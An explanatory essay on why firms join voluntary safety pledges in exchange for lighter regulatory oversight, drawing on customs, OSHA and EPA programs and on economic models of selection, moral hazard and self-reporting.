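# Why firms join voluntary safety pledges that promise lighter regulatory oversight

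## What firms pledge and what regulators offer in return

In a voluntary regulatory program, firms pledge safer, cleaner or better documented conduct, and a public authority gives them something in return. A firm can refuse to make the pledge without breaking the law. Governments have set up such programs since the mid-1980s. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) puts the number of environmental programs alone at perhaps 200 in the United States and more than 300 in the European Union. The usual reward is technical information or public praise. Some regulators also offer relief, meaning lighter oversight of the firms that join, through fewer inspections, lower penalties, less reporting, faster permits or a presumption that they comply with the law. Firms that join a program are called members, and eligible firms that do not are called outsiders.

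The Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, which US Customs and Border Protection started in November 2001, is one example of this exchange. Importers, carriers and brokers that want to join must document their security practices, such as how they seal containers and screen staff, and let customs specialists review them. *Supply Chain Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for the US Congress, reports that customs may lower the risk scores of members' arriving shipments, which generally makes an examination less likely. Members can also use faster lanes at land ports and seaports. Almost 11,000 firms belonged in August 2025.

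Regulators offer lighter oversight partly because inspections are expensive. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the US pollution regulator, budgeted more than $790 million for compliance and enforcement in fiscal year 2015, about a tenth of its total budget. Skipping firms where inspections seldom find violations gives inspectors more time for firms where they often do. Setting a firm's inspection rate by its record or its membership in a voluntary program is called targeting, and customs officials defend their program on this ground. But the reasoning holds only if the firms that join are the ones that need the least oversight, and an offer of lighter oversight appeals to other firms too. Voluntary programs also take money and attention. The EPA spent about $352 million on its programs in 2006, and Coglianese and Nash note the worry that officials focus on responsible firms while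 dangerous ones go unexamined.

### Pledges beyond the law and pledges to obey it

The customs program requires firms to do more than the law does, but in other programs a firm promises only to show that it meets the law. In Mexico's Clean Industry Program, for example, a plant hires outside auditors to look for violations and agrees with the government on a plan to correct them. When the plant completes the plan, it receives a certificate that exempts it from inspection for two years.

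When a firm pledges to obey the law, which it must do anyway, the regulator gains proof of compliance that its own inspectors would otherwise have to collect. It may also gain some compliance from plants that those inspectors would never have reached.

### What relief saves a firm

Rechtschaffen (2000), in *Competing Visions*, sets out the standard account of what a violation costs a business. If inspectors detect it, the firm has to pay to correct it and may also owe a penalty. The expected cost is therefore p × (C + F), where p is the chance of detection, C the cost of correction and F the penalty. A violation with a 20 percent chance of detection, a correction cost of $50,000 and a penalty of $100,000 has an expected cost of $30,000. Relief that halves the chance of detection reduces this to $15,000, while relief that cancels the penalty but leaves inspections unchanged reduces it to $10,000.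 These figures exclude damage to the firm's reputation, lawsuits, legal fees and closer scrutiny afterwards.

Fewer inspections also save money because even a firm with nothing to hide loses working hours when its managers escort inspectors and find records for them. Lower penalties are valuable only to firms that expect to have violations. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA waives the entire part of the penalty based on a violation's seriousness if the firm finds, reports and corrects the violation itself and meets nine conditions.

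Less reporting cuts clerical costs, but faster permits can matter much more when a new production line stands idle. Performance Track, a later EPA program, offered both. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) lists less frequent reports, more flexible air permits and quicker reviews of water permits among the program's rewards.

A presumption of compliance reduces a firm's legal uncertainty. Many rules set general goals, and a firm can spend heavily on meeting one without knowing whether the regulator will agree that it has. The American rule on children's online privacy removes much of this doubt. According to eCFR's *Safe harbor programs*, industry groups may submit their own guidelines for approval, and a website operator that follows approved guidelines "will be deemed to be in compliance" with the rule's main requirements. The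 European Commission made AI developers a comparable offer in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). For those that sign, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the code.

Project XL, an EPA program that began in the 1990s, is a borderline case because it changed what firms had to do, whereas regulatory relief usually changes how closely regulators check. The EPA negotiated exemptions from rules with individual firms in exchange for better environmental performance by other means. The process was slow, with agreements taking more than 20 months on average, and the EPA stopped accepting proposals in 2003.

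### Who runs the program, and how firm the promise is

Who admits and monitors a voluntary program's members matters at least as much for regulatory relief as who writes the terms, which is how researchers often classify these programs. In the customs program, the regulator both admits and monitors members. An industry association can also do much of this work. In children's privacy, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, approved a unit of the advertising industry's self-regulatory program as the first "safe harbor". When it approved a later one, the FTC explained that a safe harbor's own reviews and discipline replace formal agency investigation in most circumstances. The sponsor can also be an independent standards body. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires a firm to identify its environmental impacts, set goals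 for reducing them and check its progress, and registered outside auditors certify the result.

Associations and standards bodies cannot waive a regulator's inspections. A certificate brings relief only if a regulator chooses to take it into account. The regulator then relies on the judgment of someone else, who is often paid by the firms under review.

Regulators also differ in how openly they promise lighter oversight. Some promises are explicit. On its page *Voluntary Protection Programs*, the US workplace-safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), tells member worksites that they will face no programmed inspections, meaning those scheduled in advance, while they keep their status. Other promises are implied. In *Are OSHA Voluntary Protection Program facilities exempt from audits?*, the EPA exempts the same worksites from some of its own audits and says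 only that it "expects" them to be a low priority for the rest unless they have a serious accident. A regulator may also officially deny that it offers any relief. The EPA called its 33/50 program, in which firms pledged to cut toxic releases, "enforcement neutral", yet Innes and Sam estimate that joining reduced inspections of a member's facilities by 37 percent by 1995.

The wording of a promise is therefore a poor guide to what members receive, even when the promise is explicit. The customs program's benefits were spelled out from early on, but in 2017 GAO found that the agency could not determine to what extent members were receiving them, because its data on examinations and processing times were unreliable. Customs has since carried out the audit's recommendations.

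### Who joins, and what joining does

Members can differ from outsiders because they were already different before they joined, which is a selection effect, or because joining changed them, which is a program effect. If the members of a running club are faster than their neighbors, some of the gap exists because fast runners like to join running clubs, and the rest exists because the club trains its members.

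A regulator that promises fewer inspections to firms that join a safety pledge risks adverse selection, which means attracting mainly the firms it would least want to accept. Firms with something to hide have reason to value the offer, but whether they can take it up depends on the terms of entry. If careful firms join and careless ones stay out, or the reverse, the outcome is called separating, and the regulator can learn something about a firm from whether it joined. The outcome is called pooling if both types make the same choice, in which case the regulator learns nothing from membership.

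Regulatory relief can also change a firm's conduct after it joins. The firm may take less care because inspectors visit less often, a problem known as moral hazard. The pledge raises the level of care if the firm keeps it, but the relief may lower that level. If the relief has the larger effect, members take less care than they did before joining.

Free riding means benefiting from others' efforts without contributing, and it is a danger wherever a program's benefits reach firms that did nothing to earn them. If an industry cleans up voluntarily so that legislators see no need for a new rule, which is called pre-emption, firms that did not take part escape the rule too. A regulator can, however, withhold regulatory relief from outsiders. That makes relief a club good, a benefit that members share and outsiders can be denied. Members may still free ride by collecting the benefits and doing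 little. Coglianese and Nash cite some evidence of this from Climate Challenge, a US program on greenhouse gases, in which late joiners seem to have relied on the efforts of early ones.

### Why comparing members with outsiders is not enough

Comparing members with outsiders, as sponsors often do, cannot separate a program's effect from the selection effect, which is the difference that would exist between the two groups without the program. Suppose inspectors find 4 violations per 100 visits to members and 10 per 100 visits to outsiders. If the members would have had 5 without the program, joining accounts for 1 point of the 6-point difference and selection for the other 5. The comparison can also hide a program's benefit. If a program attracts careless firms that would have had 15 violations per 100 visits and reduces that number to 12, its members still look worse than the outsiders with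 10.

A 2009 OSHA fact sheet credits the agency's voluntary program with keeping the average member worksite's rate of workdays lost to injury at least 50 percent below its industry's average. But worksites in the program's top tier must have injury and illness rates at or below the national average for their industry. A group chosen this way would look better than average even if membership changed nothing, so the figure doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the program.

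The customs program invites a similar reading. Its members accounted for over 51 percent of US imports by value in fiscal year 2023, but for only about 1 percent of recorded security incidents, such as drug seizures, from 2020 to 2024. It would be natural to conclude that members are far safer. GAO's own breakdown gives several reasons for caution:

- Express couriers accounted for 81 percent of the roughly 215,000 incidents, and they do not appear as a category in GAO's list of eligible businesses. If none of the members' 2,200 or so incidents involved couriers, the members' share of the remainder is about 5 percent.
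- The trade figure measures value and the incident figure counts events, so one container of electronics weighs heavily in the first and a thousand small parcels weigh heavily in the second.
- The count of members' incidents covers only those that headquarters staff logged. It leaves out reports from field offices and from the members themselves. It also roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, around the time that staff began to log additional kinds of seizure.

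Lighter oversight also distorts the record of violations, because customs examines members' cargo less. For example, contraband might be in 20 of 1,000 shipments from members and 20 of 1,000 from outsiders. If officers open 5 percent of the members' shipments at random and 20 percent of the outsiders', they should expect to find 1 case among the members and 4 among the outsiders, even though the two groups' conduct is identical.

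A better test requires data on how members behaved before they joined and how similar outsiders behaved over the same years. Coglianese and Nash report that governments rarely establish a baseline before a program begins and seldom have comparable information on outsiders. *Voluntary Programs* (2001), a chapter in a review of American economic incentives for environmental protection, also notes that it is hard to quantify what firms would have done without the program.

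### Three measures of the need for oversight

How much oversight a firm needs can depend on the standard used. Past violations are the easiest thing to look up, and regulators rely on them. GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005) found that in the customs program's early years, officials granted benefits based on a firm's own account of its security and, for importers, a check of its compliance history. By November 2004 they had verified the practices of only 409 of the 4,153 members they had certified. A clean history is some evidence of care, but regulators may have rarely checked the firm, or the firm may have changed since.

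Present risk is the harm a firm could do now, weighted by how likely it is. It depends on the size and nature of the business as well as its habits, so a chemical plant with a spotless record may warrant more visits than a print shop with a poor one. By GAO's count, air and sea carriers make up less than 1 percent of members in the customs data, but air carriers were involved in 35 percent of members' incidents and sea carriers in 26 percent. These figures don't show that carriers are careless, since they move enormous amounts of other people's cargo and more can go wrong.

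The third measure is how the firm is likely to behave once inspectors watch it less. Relief depends most on this measure, which is also the hardest to observe beforehand because a firm's good record may result from the inspections the regulator proposes to stop. GAO describes one member of the customs program that had a security incident in 2021 and faced no enforcement action. It was then involved in dozens more incidents before customs suspended it two years later. One case cannot show that lenience caused the later incidents, but this measure is meant to predict that kind of conduct.

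Mexico's program shows how widely the measures can differ. It tended to attract larger, dirtier plants that regulators had already fined, so its members looked like poor candidates for relief based on their past violations. Yet after the two-year exemption ended, members were no more likely than nonmembers to be fined. Coglianese and Nash suggest that this might be a good result if those plants would otherwise have violated more. But fines after the exemption are little evidence of how the plants behaved during it.

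## Which firms gain most from lighter oversight

A firm that considers joining a voluntary program compares what the relief would save with what the pledge would cost. Suppose the regulator inspects an outsider with probability p0 in a given year. Each inspection costs the firm h in lost working time, and with probability v it turns up a violation, for which the firm pays a fine F. Oversight then costs an outsider p0 × (h + vF) a year on average. The regulator inspects members at a lower rate, p1, so a firm that joins saves (p0 − p1) × (h + vF). It may also gain other benefits, b, such as public recognition, but it has to bear the cost of the pledge, c. The firm joins if

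(p0 − p1)(h + vF) + b ≥ c

v is low for careful firms and high for careless ones. The condition treats v as fixed, which makes it easier to work out who joins but leaves out how members behave afterwards.

### When careless firms gain more

Relief is worth more to a careless firm, because an inspection would probably lead to a fine. But a demanding pledge also costs a careless firm more, because it has more to fix. Suppose c rises linearly with v, and let g be the difference in c between a firm whose inspections always find a violation and one whose inspections never do. Over the same range, the value of relief rises by (p0 − p1)F. Careless firms therefore gain more from joining when (p0 − p1)F exceeds g, and careful firms gain more when it is below g. If the inspection time h and the other benefits b are the same for every firm, they affect how many firms join but not which type gains more.

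Some invented numbers show how this works. Let p0 be 0.5, p1 be 0.1, h be 10, F be 200 and b be zero. The careful firm has a v of 0.1 and the careless firm a v of 0.6. Relief is then worth 0.4 × (10 + 20) = 12 to the careful firm and 0.4 × (10 + 120) = 52 to the careless one. Three different pledges attract three different memberships:

| Pledge | Cost to careful firm | Cost to careless firm | Careful firm's net gain | Careless firm's net gain | Who joins |
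|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 5 | 5 | 7 | 47 | Both |
| Costly, same for all | 20 | 20 | −8 | 32 | Careless only |
| Verified | 8 | 80 | 4 | −28 | Careful only |

The pledge with a flat cost of 20 produces adverse selection. It might consist of an application fee and a thick manual, which any firm can buy. Only firms with a v above 0.2 join, because more careful firms have too little to gain. Making a pledge more expensive therefore improves the membership only if the extra cost is higher for careless firms, and can otherwise make it worse. Under the verified pledge, the cost rises by 72 as v rises by 0.5, so g is 144, well above the 80 that relief adds per unit of v. This requires someone to check that firms do what they promised, because otherwise a careless firm can make the same promise for little more than a careful one pays.

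The effect of a fine depends on how often regulators impose it. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of research on enforcement, cites figures published in 1988 for Connecticut, where regulators issued notices for about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases. The average penalty was $221, which works out to less than $6 per violation. With fines this low, lighter oversight saves a firm little except inspection time, so it is worth about the same to every firm. A pledge that costs careless firms even slightly more will therefore appeal more to careful ones. However, these figures are old and leave out correction costs and bad publicity. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated that fines and designation as a "high priority violator" of air pollution rules are costly to most plants.

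The example also assumes that the regulator inspects all outsiders equally often. In practice, many regulators inspect firms with bad records more often. *Environmental deterrence in developing countries*, a study of Mexico's toxics program, found that one more priority violation raised a plant's chance of an inspection by seven percentage points. In the theoretical model of *Incomplete enforcement with endogenous regulatory choice* (Garvie and Keeler, 1994), firms with higher pollution-control costs usually draw more enforcement and face higher penalties. If the inspection rate for outsiders were 0.3 for the careful firm and 0.7 for the careless one, and 0.1 for all members, relief would be worth 6 to the careful firm and 78 to the careless one. The verified pledge costs them 8 and 80, so neither would join.

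Another problem with v is that it measures only the violations inspectors find. Heyes describes how a firm can make itself harder to inspect, for example by adding clean dummy areas to a plant or buying the land around it so that remote sensors have to work from farther away. He also cites a 1979 government estimate that only 3 percent of the sources officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. A firm that hides its violations well has a low v, so it values relief no more than a careful firm does. If the program's auditors look in the same places as the inspectors, the firm can pass their checks too.

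### Fewer inspections, lower fines or less paperwork

The form of the relief also affects which firms want it. In the example, a firm with no violations saves 4 from fewer inspections and nothing from a lower fine. If the regulator keeps inspecting at a rate of 0.5 but cuts the fine from 200 to 40, the careful firm saves 8 and the careless one 48. With a flat pledge cost of 10, only the careless firm would join for the lower fine, while both would join for fewer inspections.

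Less paperwork can be worth the same to careful and careless firms. If it saves each of them 12, the value of relief doesn't rise with v, and any pledge that costs careless firms more will favor careful ones. A regulator that wants careful members should therefore offer less paperwork before it offers lower fines, unless the paperwork helps it detect violations. Reports often do. Heyes cites a finding that American state agencies required 28 percent of air pollution sources and 84 percent of water pollution sources to report on their own compliance. Dropping such a report makes the regulator less likely to learn of a violation, so it appeals to careless firms for the same reason that fewer inspections do.

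The EPA's Audit Policy, which lowers penalties for firms that disclose their own violations, is a test of which firms respond to lower fines. Only firms with violations can use it, but its conditions exclude some of the worst violators. Two of these conditions, according to Stafford's *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (2008), are that the facility must not have had the same or a closely related violation in the past three years, and that the violation must not have caused serious harm. In 2005, about 1,500 of the roughly 1.1 million facilities the EPA regulated disclosed violations. Of the disclosures from 2001 to 2005 for which Stafford had penalty data, 97 percent ended in a complete waiver.

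Most of what firms disclosed in the early years was minor. According to *Creating Incentives for Industry Self-Policing* (Friesen 2000), 84 percent of the violations were administrative, such as problems with monitoring, records and reports, and the rest were unauthorized releases or the improper storage or disposal of waste. GTE, a telephone company, reached one of the largest settlements after disclosing 600 violations at 314 facilities, mainly failures to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. The EPA waived $2.38 million in penalties and collected $52,264, the amount GTE had saved by not complying.

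This does not make clear whether the policy attracted careful or careless firms. A firm with good internal controls would find and report small lapses, but so might a firm with something worse to hide. Stafford recounts that *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) suggested that firms may disclose minor violations as "red herrings" to discourage inspections or distract regulators from other problems.

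### When members take less care

The analysis so far has assumed that relief does not change how firms behave. Under the standard rule, which Heyes sets out as a benchmark, a firm complies if compliance costs no more than the chance of inspection multiplied by the fine. If inspections always detect violations, an outsider in the example that violates the law expects to pay 0.5 × 200 = 100 in fines, while a member expects to pay 0.1 × 200 = 20. A firm whose compliance costs 60 a year complies as an outsider but stops once it is a member, unless someone enforces the pledge. Firms with compliance costs below 20 comply either way, and firms with costs above 100 never comply. The damage from relief depends on how many firms have compliance costs between 20 and 100.

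This response also changes which firms want to join. Outside the program, the firm spends 60 on care and loses an average of 5 to inspections, a total of 65. If it joined and kept complying, its costs would fall to 61, a saving of 4. If it joined and stopped complying, they would fall to 0.1 × (10 + 200) = 21, a saving of 44. The firm would therefore pay up to 44 for membership, eleven times as much as if it planned to keep complying. A regulator that selected members by their records would admit it, because its record is spotless.

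To keep this firm complying, the program has to make a violation cost it at least 60 on average. With inspectors visiting a tenth of members each year, the total penalty would have to be 600, or 400 more than the ordinary fine. Alternatively, auditors could check another 20 percent of members and report violations to the regulator, which would raise the expected fine to 60. Those audits would also take working time, so the firm would save less by joining. Expulsion is a weak threat in this example because a firm that complies inside and outside the program gains only 4 a year from membership. A 10 percent chance of losing that is small compared with the 40 a year the firm can save by no longer complying.

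Strict enforcement of the pledge would also change which firms join. If a firm that hasn't joined knowingly leaves a violation uncorrected, correcting it must cost more than the 100 the firm expects to pay in fines, or the firm would have corrected it already. An enforced pledge would make the firm pay that cost to save at most 100 in fines, so it would stay out unless saved inspection time and other benefits made up the difference. The same firm would be eager to make an unenforced pledge to obey the law, because it could still avoid paying for the correction.

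This argument does not apply to violations that a firm doesn't know about, or to firms that would have to correct their violations anyway. The second exception may help explain why Mexico's Clean Industry Program attracted plants that regulators had already fined, since a plant that expects to have to clean up loses little by promising to do it.

Leniency can raise compliance at some firms and lower it at others. Heyes describes a model of "regulatory dealing" in which a firm faces two rules, each costing 15 to obey, and the maximum fine is 10 per violation. If the regulator enforces both rules, the firm breaks both and pays 20. If the regulator offers to ignore one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm accepts, because 15 is less than 20, and obeys one rule instead of none. But a firm that could obey the two rules for 5 and 8 would obey both without the offer,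 and with it obeys only the cheaper one. This second firm saves 8 from the deal while the first saves 5, so in this example the firm with the better record gains more from leniency, and the public loses when the regulator offers it the deal.

In these examples the regulator cannot tell the firms apart in advance. Whether the bargain is worthwhile depends on how many firms of each kind there are. According to Heyes, a tighter limit on fines does not necessarily increase the gains.

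Actual firms probably respond less mechanically. The Connecticut penalties were far too small to explain how much firms complied, and Heyes notes evidence that some firms report honestly even when nothing forces them to. Enforcement still appears to matter a great deal. Blundell and colleagues estimated that if the EPA stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly, pollution damages would rise by 164 percent with fines held constant. That estimate is about losing escalating penalties, so it doesn't directly measure what happens when a program exempts its members from inspection.

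### Relief for firms that confess

Some regulators offer relief to firms that have broken the rules. The standard model is Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). A firm that has done something harmful can report it and pay a fine r, or keep quiet and face a chance p of an inspection that leads to a larger fine s. If it cares only about average costs, it reports when r is no more than p × s. For example, if the chance of inspection is 0.5 and the fine after inspection is 200, the firm will report if the fine for reporting is 100 or less.

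Kaplow and Shavell show that the regulator should set the fine for violators who report themselves equal to the chance of inspection times the fine for those who are caught. Violators then report, and because their expected fine is the same as before, violations don't increase. The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to inspect firms that report. If 40 out of 100 firms violate the law and the inspection rate is one half, the regulator carries out 30 inspections instead of 50. Firms that dislike risk also gain, because they pay a certain fine instead of risking a larger one.

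In this model, violators get the exemption from inspection. When the model allows for several degrees of harm, the regulator inspects firms that report no violation most often and never inspects those that confess to the most harmful acts. Most voluntary programs intend the reverse, but attracting violators does no harm here, because a confession supplies the information an inspection would have produced and the firm pays for what it did. A firm that makes a pledge about future conduct supplies no such information and pays nothing for past violations.

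The result depends on the size of the discount. If the fine for confessing were 40 instead of 100, a firm whose care costs 60 would stop taking care, confess and save 20. Stafford reviews earlier models in which lower fines for self-reporters reduce the care that firms take. The EPA tries to avoid this by collecting whatever a firm gained from its violation, so that a firm can't profit by breaking the law on purpose and then confessing.

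A regulator may still want to accept some loss of deterrence in exchange for more honest reporting. Evans, Gilpatric and Liu (2007), in *Regulation with Competing Objectives, Self-Reporting, and Imperfect Monitoring*, modeled a case in which disclosure is itself useful, for instance because people who know their water is contaminated can avoid drinking it. Firms disclose emissions only if the charge on reported emissions is below the penalty they expect for hiding them. Lowering the charge therefore brings more honest reports but also more pollution.

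Kaplow and Shavell assume that firms know about their own violations. Often a firm has to search for them, and it may prefer not to if the results could be used against it. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, argue that the usual remedies fail to give firms the right incentives both to look for problems and to fix them, and that fines should depend on how hard a firm investigated. In Friesen's model, firms audit themselves only while a credible threat of inspection remains, so this kind of relief can reduce inspections but cannot replace them. If inspections are very expensive, maintaining that threat costs more than the self-policing is worth.

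Stafford added the prospect of lighter inspection in later years. In her model, the regulator keeps a "good" group of firms that it seldom inspects and a "bad" group that it inspects more often. A firm in the bad group can leave it by passing an inspection or by disclosing an accidental violation, such as a leak. Firms in the good group have nothing to gain by disclosing, so the only firms that seek this relief are those with poor records.

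Their conduct can then improve or worsen. In Stafford's worked example, a clean inspection gives a firm a 20 percent chance of leaving the bad group, while a disclosure gives it an 80 percent chance. Some firms stop controlling their pollution while they are in the good group, because the prospect of being moved to the bad one no longer deters them. Others that had neither controlled their pollution nor looked for leaks begin to do both, because a disclosure helps only if inspectors don't also catch the firm in a deliberate violation. Each response occurs over a small range of costs, but nobody knows how many firms are in those ranges, so the model can't be used to determine whether the overall effect is good.

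### Relief for firms that invest

A regulator can also offer relief to firms that invest in cleaner technology. In *Controlling Pollution with Relaxed Regulations* (Arguedas and Hamoudi, 2004), the fine for exceeding a pollution limit depends on the size of the excess and on the technology the firm uses. The firm invests too little in green technology if the regulator announces its policy first, and too much if the firm invests first, presumably because it hopes for gentler treatment. Both sides still prefer the firm to invest first, even though the expected penalties for violations might then be zero.

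A regulator can justify lighter oversight without trusting a firm's promise if the firm has already installed cleaner equipment. Relaxing oversight does not undo that investment, although the firm still has to run the equipment properly. *Pollution standards, technology investment and fines for non-compliance* (Arguedas, 2013) shows that fines should fall as a firm invests more when penalties are costly to administer, firms do not comply fully, and fines rise progressively with the size of the violation.

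Arguedas, Cabo and Martín-Herrán, in *Optimal Pollution Standards and Non-Compliance in a Dynamic Framework*, extended the idea to a firm that builds up its equipment over many years while the regulator tightens the limit. They found that society benefits when the regulator discounts fines in return for investment. When the underlying fine is extremely severe, the best discount removes the penalty entirely, even though the firm's emissions remain above the official limit.

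The two later models describe a single representative firm, so they cannot show which firms would accept such an offer, but the joining condition gives some indication. The price of the equipment is part of c, and it is probably highest for firms with old, dirty plants, which also tend to have the most violations. If the extra they pay for equipment outweighs the extra they save in fines, lighter oversight in exchange for investment will appeal most to firms with fairly modern plants, especially those that had planned to buy the equipment anyway, since the pledge costs them almost nothing.

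## Why regulators inspect members less: theory and the 33/50 program

The joining condition takes the difference between outsiders' and members' inspection rates as given, but the regulator chooses that difference. It may have its own reasons to inspect some firms less often, even if it hasn't promised to.

### Light inspection as a reward for a good record

Stafford took her "good" and "bad" groups from a model that the economist Winston Harrington published in 1988 to explain why American firms seemed to obey environmental law even though inspections were rare and fines small. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen 2001) restates and extends the model. In Harrington's original, firms in the bad group face higher fines as well as more frequent inspections. A firm that inspectors catch breaking the rules moves into the bad group. It can return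 only by passing an inspection, and even then the regulator moves it back only some of the time.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on students. In one case, the good group has a 0.2 chance of inspection per round and a fine of 50, so a violation costs 10 on average. In the bad group the chance is 0.5 and the fine is 300, so a violation costs 150 on average. Complying costs 200 a round, so a firm that thought only about the current round would violate in both groups. But a firm that complies in the bad group has a 45 percent chance of moving to the good group (a 0.5 chance of inspection times a 0.9 chance that the regulator then moves it), where violating costs only 10 on average. That prospect is worth more than the extra 50 that compliance costs, so the firm complies until it is moved.

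In general, a firm in the bad group complies if its cost per round is no more than

H + dq(H − L) / (1 − d(1 − m))

H is the average fine for a violation in the bad group, and L is the average fine in the good group. In a given round, q is the chance that a complying firm leaves the bad group, and m is the chance that inspectors catch a violator in the good group. The weight the firm gives to next round's costs relative to this round's is d. When d is 0.9, the limit in the example is 352.5, more than twice the average fine of 150. If the regulator let only a tenth of the firms that passed leave the bad group, instead of nine tenths, the limit would fall to 172.5 and the firm would stop complying.

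Firms with costs below 10 comply in both groups, and firms with costs above 352.5 comply in neither. Cason and Gangadharan remark that firms in between cheat while they are in the good group and comply while they are in the bad one. The firm with a cost of 200 would spend about 31 percent of its time in the bad group and comply only then. The regulator may accept this because the same number of inspections, spread evenly, would achieve even less. It inspects this firm in 29 percent of rounds on average. If it inspected at that rate in every round and always fined violators 300, the average fine would be 88, which is less than the firm's cost of 200, so the firm would never comply.

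If Harrington is right about why regulators inspect some firms lightly, light inspection is weak evidence that a firm is careful. The firm may have passed an inspection when it had a strong reason to comply, then lost that reason by passing. Friesen shows that sorting firms into two groups does not help a regulator that wants every firm to comply all the time, because a firm that always complies has nothing to fear from being put in the bad group. She also found a cheaper version, in which the regulator moves firms into the bad group at random and never inspects the good group. A firm's record then affects only whether it gets out of the bad group. This version works only if compliance costs and the regulator's target are not too high.

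The 114 students in the experiment responded in the direction the model predicts, but less sharply. In the case described above, the model predicts that they would never comply in the good group and always comply in the bad one. They complied 11 percent of the time in the good group and 63 percent in the bad. Cason and Gangadharan also cite two studies of real inspections. A 1998 study by Helland found that regulators inspected American pulp and paper mills more often for one or two quarters after catching them in a violation. A 2004 study by Eckert found that inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, though only slightly.

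Harrington assumed that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows what compliance costs them. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the results do not necessarily hold without those assumptions. *Regulatory dealing*, the model in which a regulator overlooks one violation to obtain compliance with another rule, offers a rival explanation of the puzzle. In both explanations the regulator is lenient on purpose, so low fines and rare inspections alone cannot show which is right.

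### Light inspection as a response to investment

In Harrington's model, a firm can earn light inspection only through its compliance record. Maxwell and Decker (2006) described another way, in which a firm invests in something that makes compliance cheaper, such as better equipment. The regulator sees the investment, concludes that the firm now needs less pressure to comply, and inspects it less. The firm invests partly because it expects this response. Innes and Sam later tested this theory on the 33/50 program.

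Suppose a firm pays 60 a year to comply and would be fined 200 if inspectors caught it violating. The regulator has to inspect it at a rate of 0.3 to keep it complying, because 0.3 × 200 = 60. Equipment that cut the compliance cost to 20 would lower the necessary rate to 0.1. If the equipment costs 45 a year, the 40 the firm would save on compliance does not cover it. But if each inspection also costs the firm 50 in lost working time, the lower inspection rate would save it another 0.2 × 50 = 10, which makes the equipment worth buying.

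This kind of relief does go to a firm that needs less oversight than before, and the regulator loses nothing by offering it, since the firm still complies when inspected less often. However, the extra investment is not always good for society. A firm may buy equipment partly to avoid fines, and the treasury loses whatever the firm saves in fines.

Maxwell and Decker assume that the regulator observes the investment perfectly. This is reasonable for a smokestack scrubber but much less so for staff training or a promise to take more care. If the regulator observes effort imperfectly, a firm may get lighter oversight without making the investment.

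### The commitment problem

In this example, the regulator inspects less after the firm invests because that serves its own interest, so it needs no promise. It needs one only when it wants to offer more relief than it would later choose to give. Suppose the equipment costs 51 a year instead of 45. A firm that expects an inspection rate of 0.1 saves only 50 and will not buy it. If the regulator promises a rate of 0.05, the firm saves at least 52.5, which is more than the equipment costs. But once the firm has bought the equipment, the regulator does better by going back to 0.1. At 0.05, a violation would cost the firm 10 on average, less than the 20 it pays to comply, so the firm would stop complying. A firm that foresees the broken promise will not invest, and both sides lose a bargain they might have preferred.

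Joining can also give the regulator information to use against the firm. A company that cleans up easily reveals that its cleanup costs are low. Maxwell argues in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that such a firm risks becoming a target for strict enforcement if new rules pass, and may prefer not to stand out from the rest of its industry. The firms that regulators most want to attract may therefore have the strongest reason not to join.

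A regulator can make its promise more believable by publishing its terms, as OSHA does for member worksites, so that firms can cite them if inspectors turn up anyway. A regulator that expects to recruit more firms also has a reputation to protect. The EPA was still enrolling companies in 33/50 in 1995, and companies that had not yet joined could ask early members how inspectors had treated them. A shortage of inspectors probably helps most, because the regulator has little to gain from inspecting members while its inspectors could be visiting firms with worse records.

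Firms have more difficulty relying on a promise of lighter oversight if the office that makes it does not control the inspectors. American states carry out many of the inspections under federal pollution laws, so a federal program office may be unable to deliver the lighter oversight it hints at. Yet another body may set the penalties. Decker (2007), in *Flexible enforcement and fine adjustment*, modeled a case in which the body that sets penalties and the one that enforces the rules may have different aims.

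### How regulators treat voluntary effort

If regulators reward voluntary effort, their actions should show it as well as their announcements. In *Corporate Environmentalism and Environmental Statutory Permitting* (2003), Decker measured how long agencies took to issue air permits for new construction and water permits for new industrial discharges. Plants or firms with fewer instances of noncompliance got permits for major projects sooner. When a company wanted to modify an existing plant, regulators looked mainly at whether it had obeyed the law. Its voluntary pollution control mattered when it wanted to build a new plant, which had no compliance history.

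This makes sense if regulators use voluntary effort as a substitute for a track record. In that case, a pledge should help established plants least, because regulators already have their histories. Local unemployment also affected permit delays, so regulators were not judging environmental conduct alone.

*Do Regulators Respond to Voluntary Pollution Control Efforts?* (Decker, 2005) studied four manufacturing industries that state regulators inspect often. In two of them, plants that reported lower toxic releases per unit of output received fewer inspections, but the study found no such response in the other two. Compliance history and releases of regulated pollutants also influenced inspections. In pulp and paper, plants that provided a larger share of their state's manufacturing jobs received fewer inspections, though that share has no obvious connection with how much oversight they needed.

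Regulators also seem to reduce their scrutiny of firms that report their own violations. Stafford cites her earlier finding that a disclosure reduces the chance of later inspections, but *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* reports strong evidence of reduced scrutiny only for self-policing facilities with clean records.

### The 33/50 program

The EPA began the 33/50 program in 1991. It wanted companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. The targets were cuts of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. The EPA could track progress through the Toxics Release Inventory, a new database to which industrial firms had to report their releases.

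Early in 1991 the EPA invited the 509 companies with the largest targeted releases to join the 33/50 program. Together they accounted for more than three quarters of the total. The EPA wrote to another 4,534 companies that July and continued to recruit until 1995. In all it invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 of them, or about 13 percent, joined. Members produced 58.8 percent of the targeted releases in 1990.

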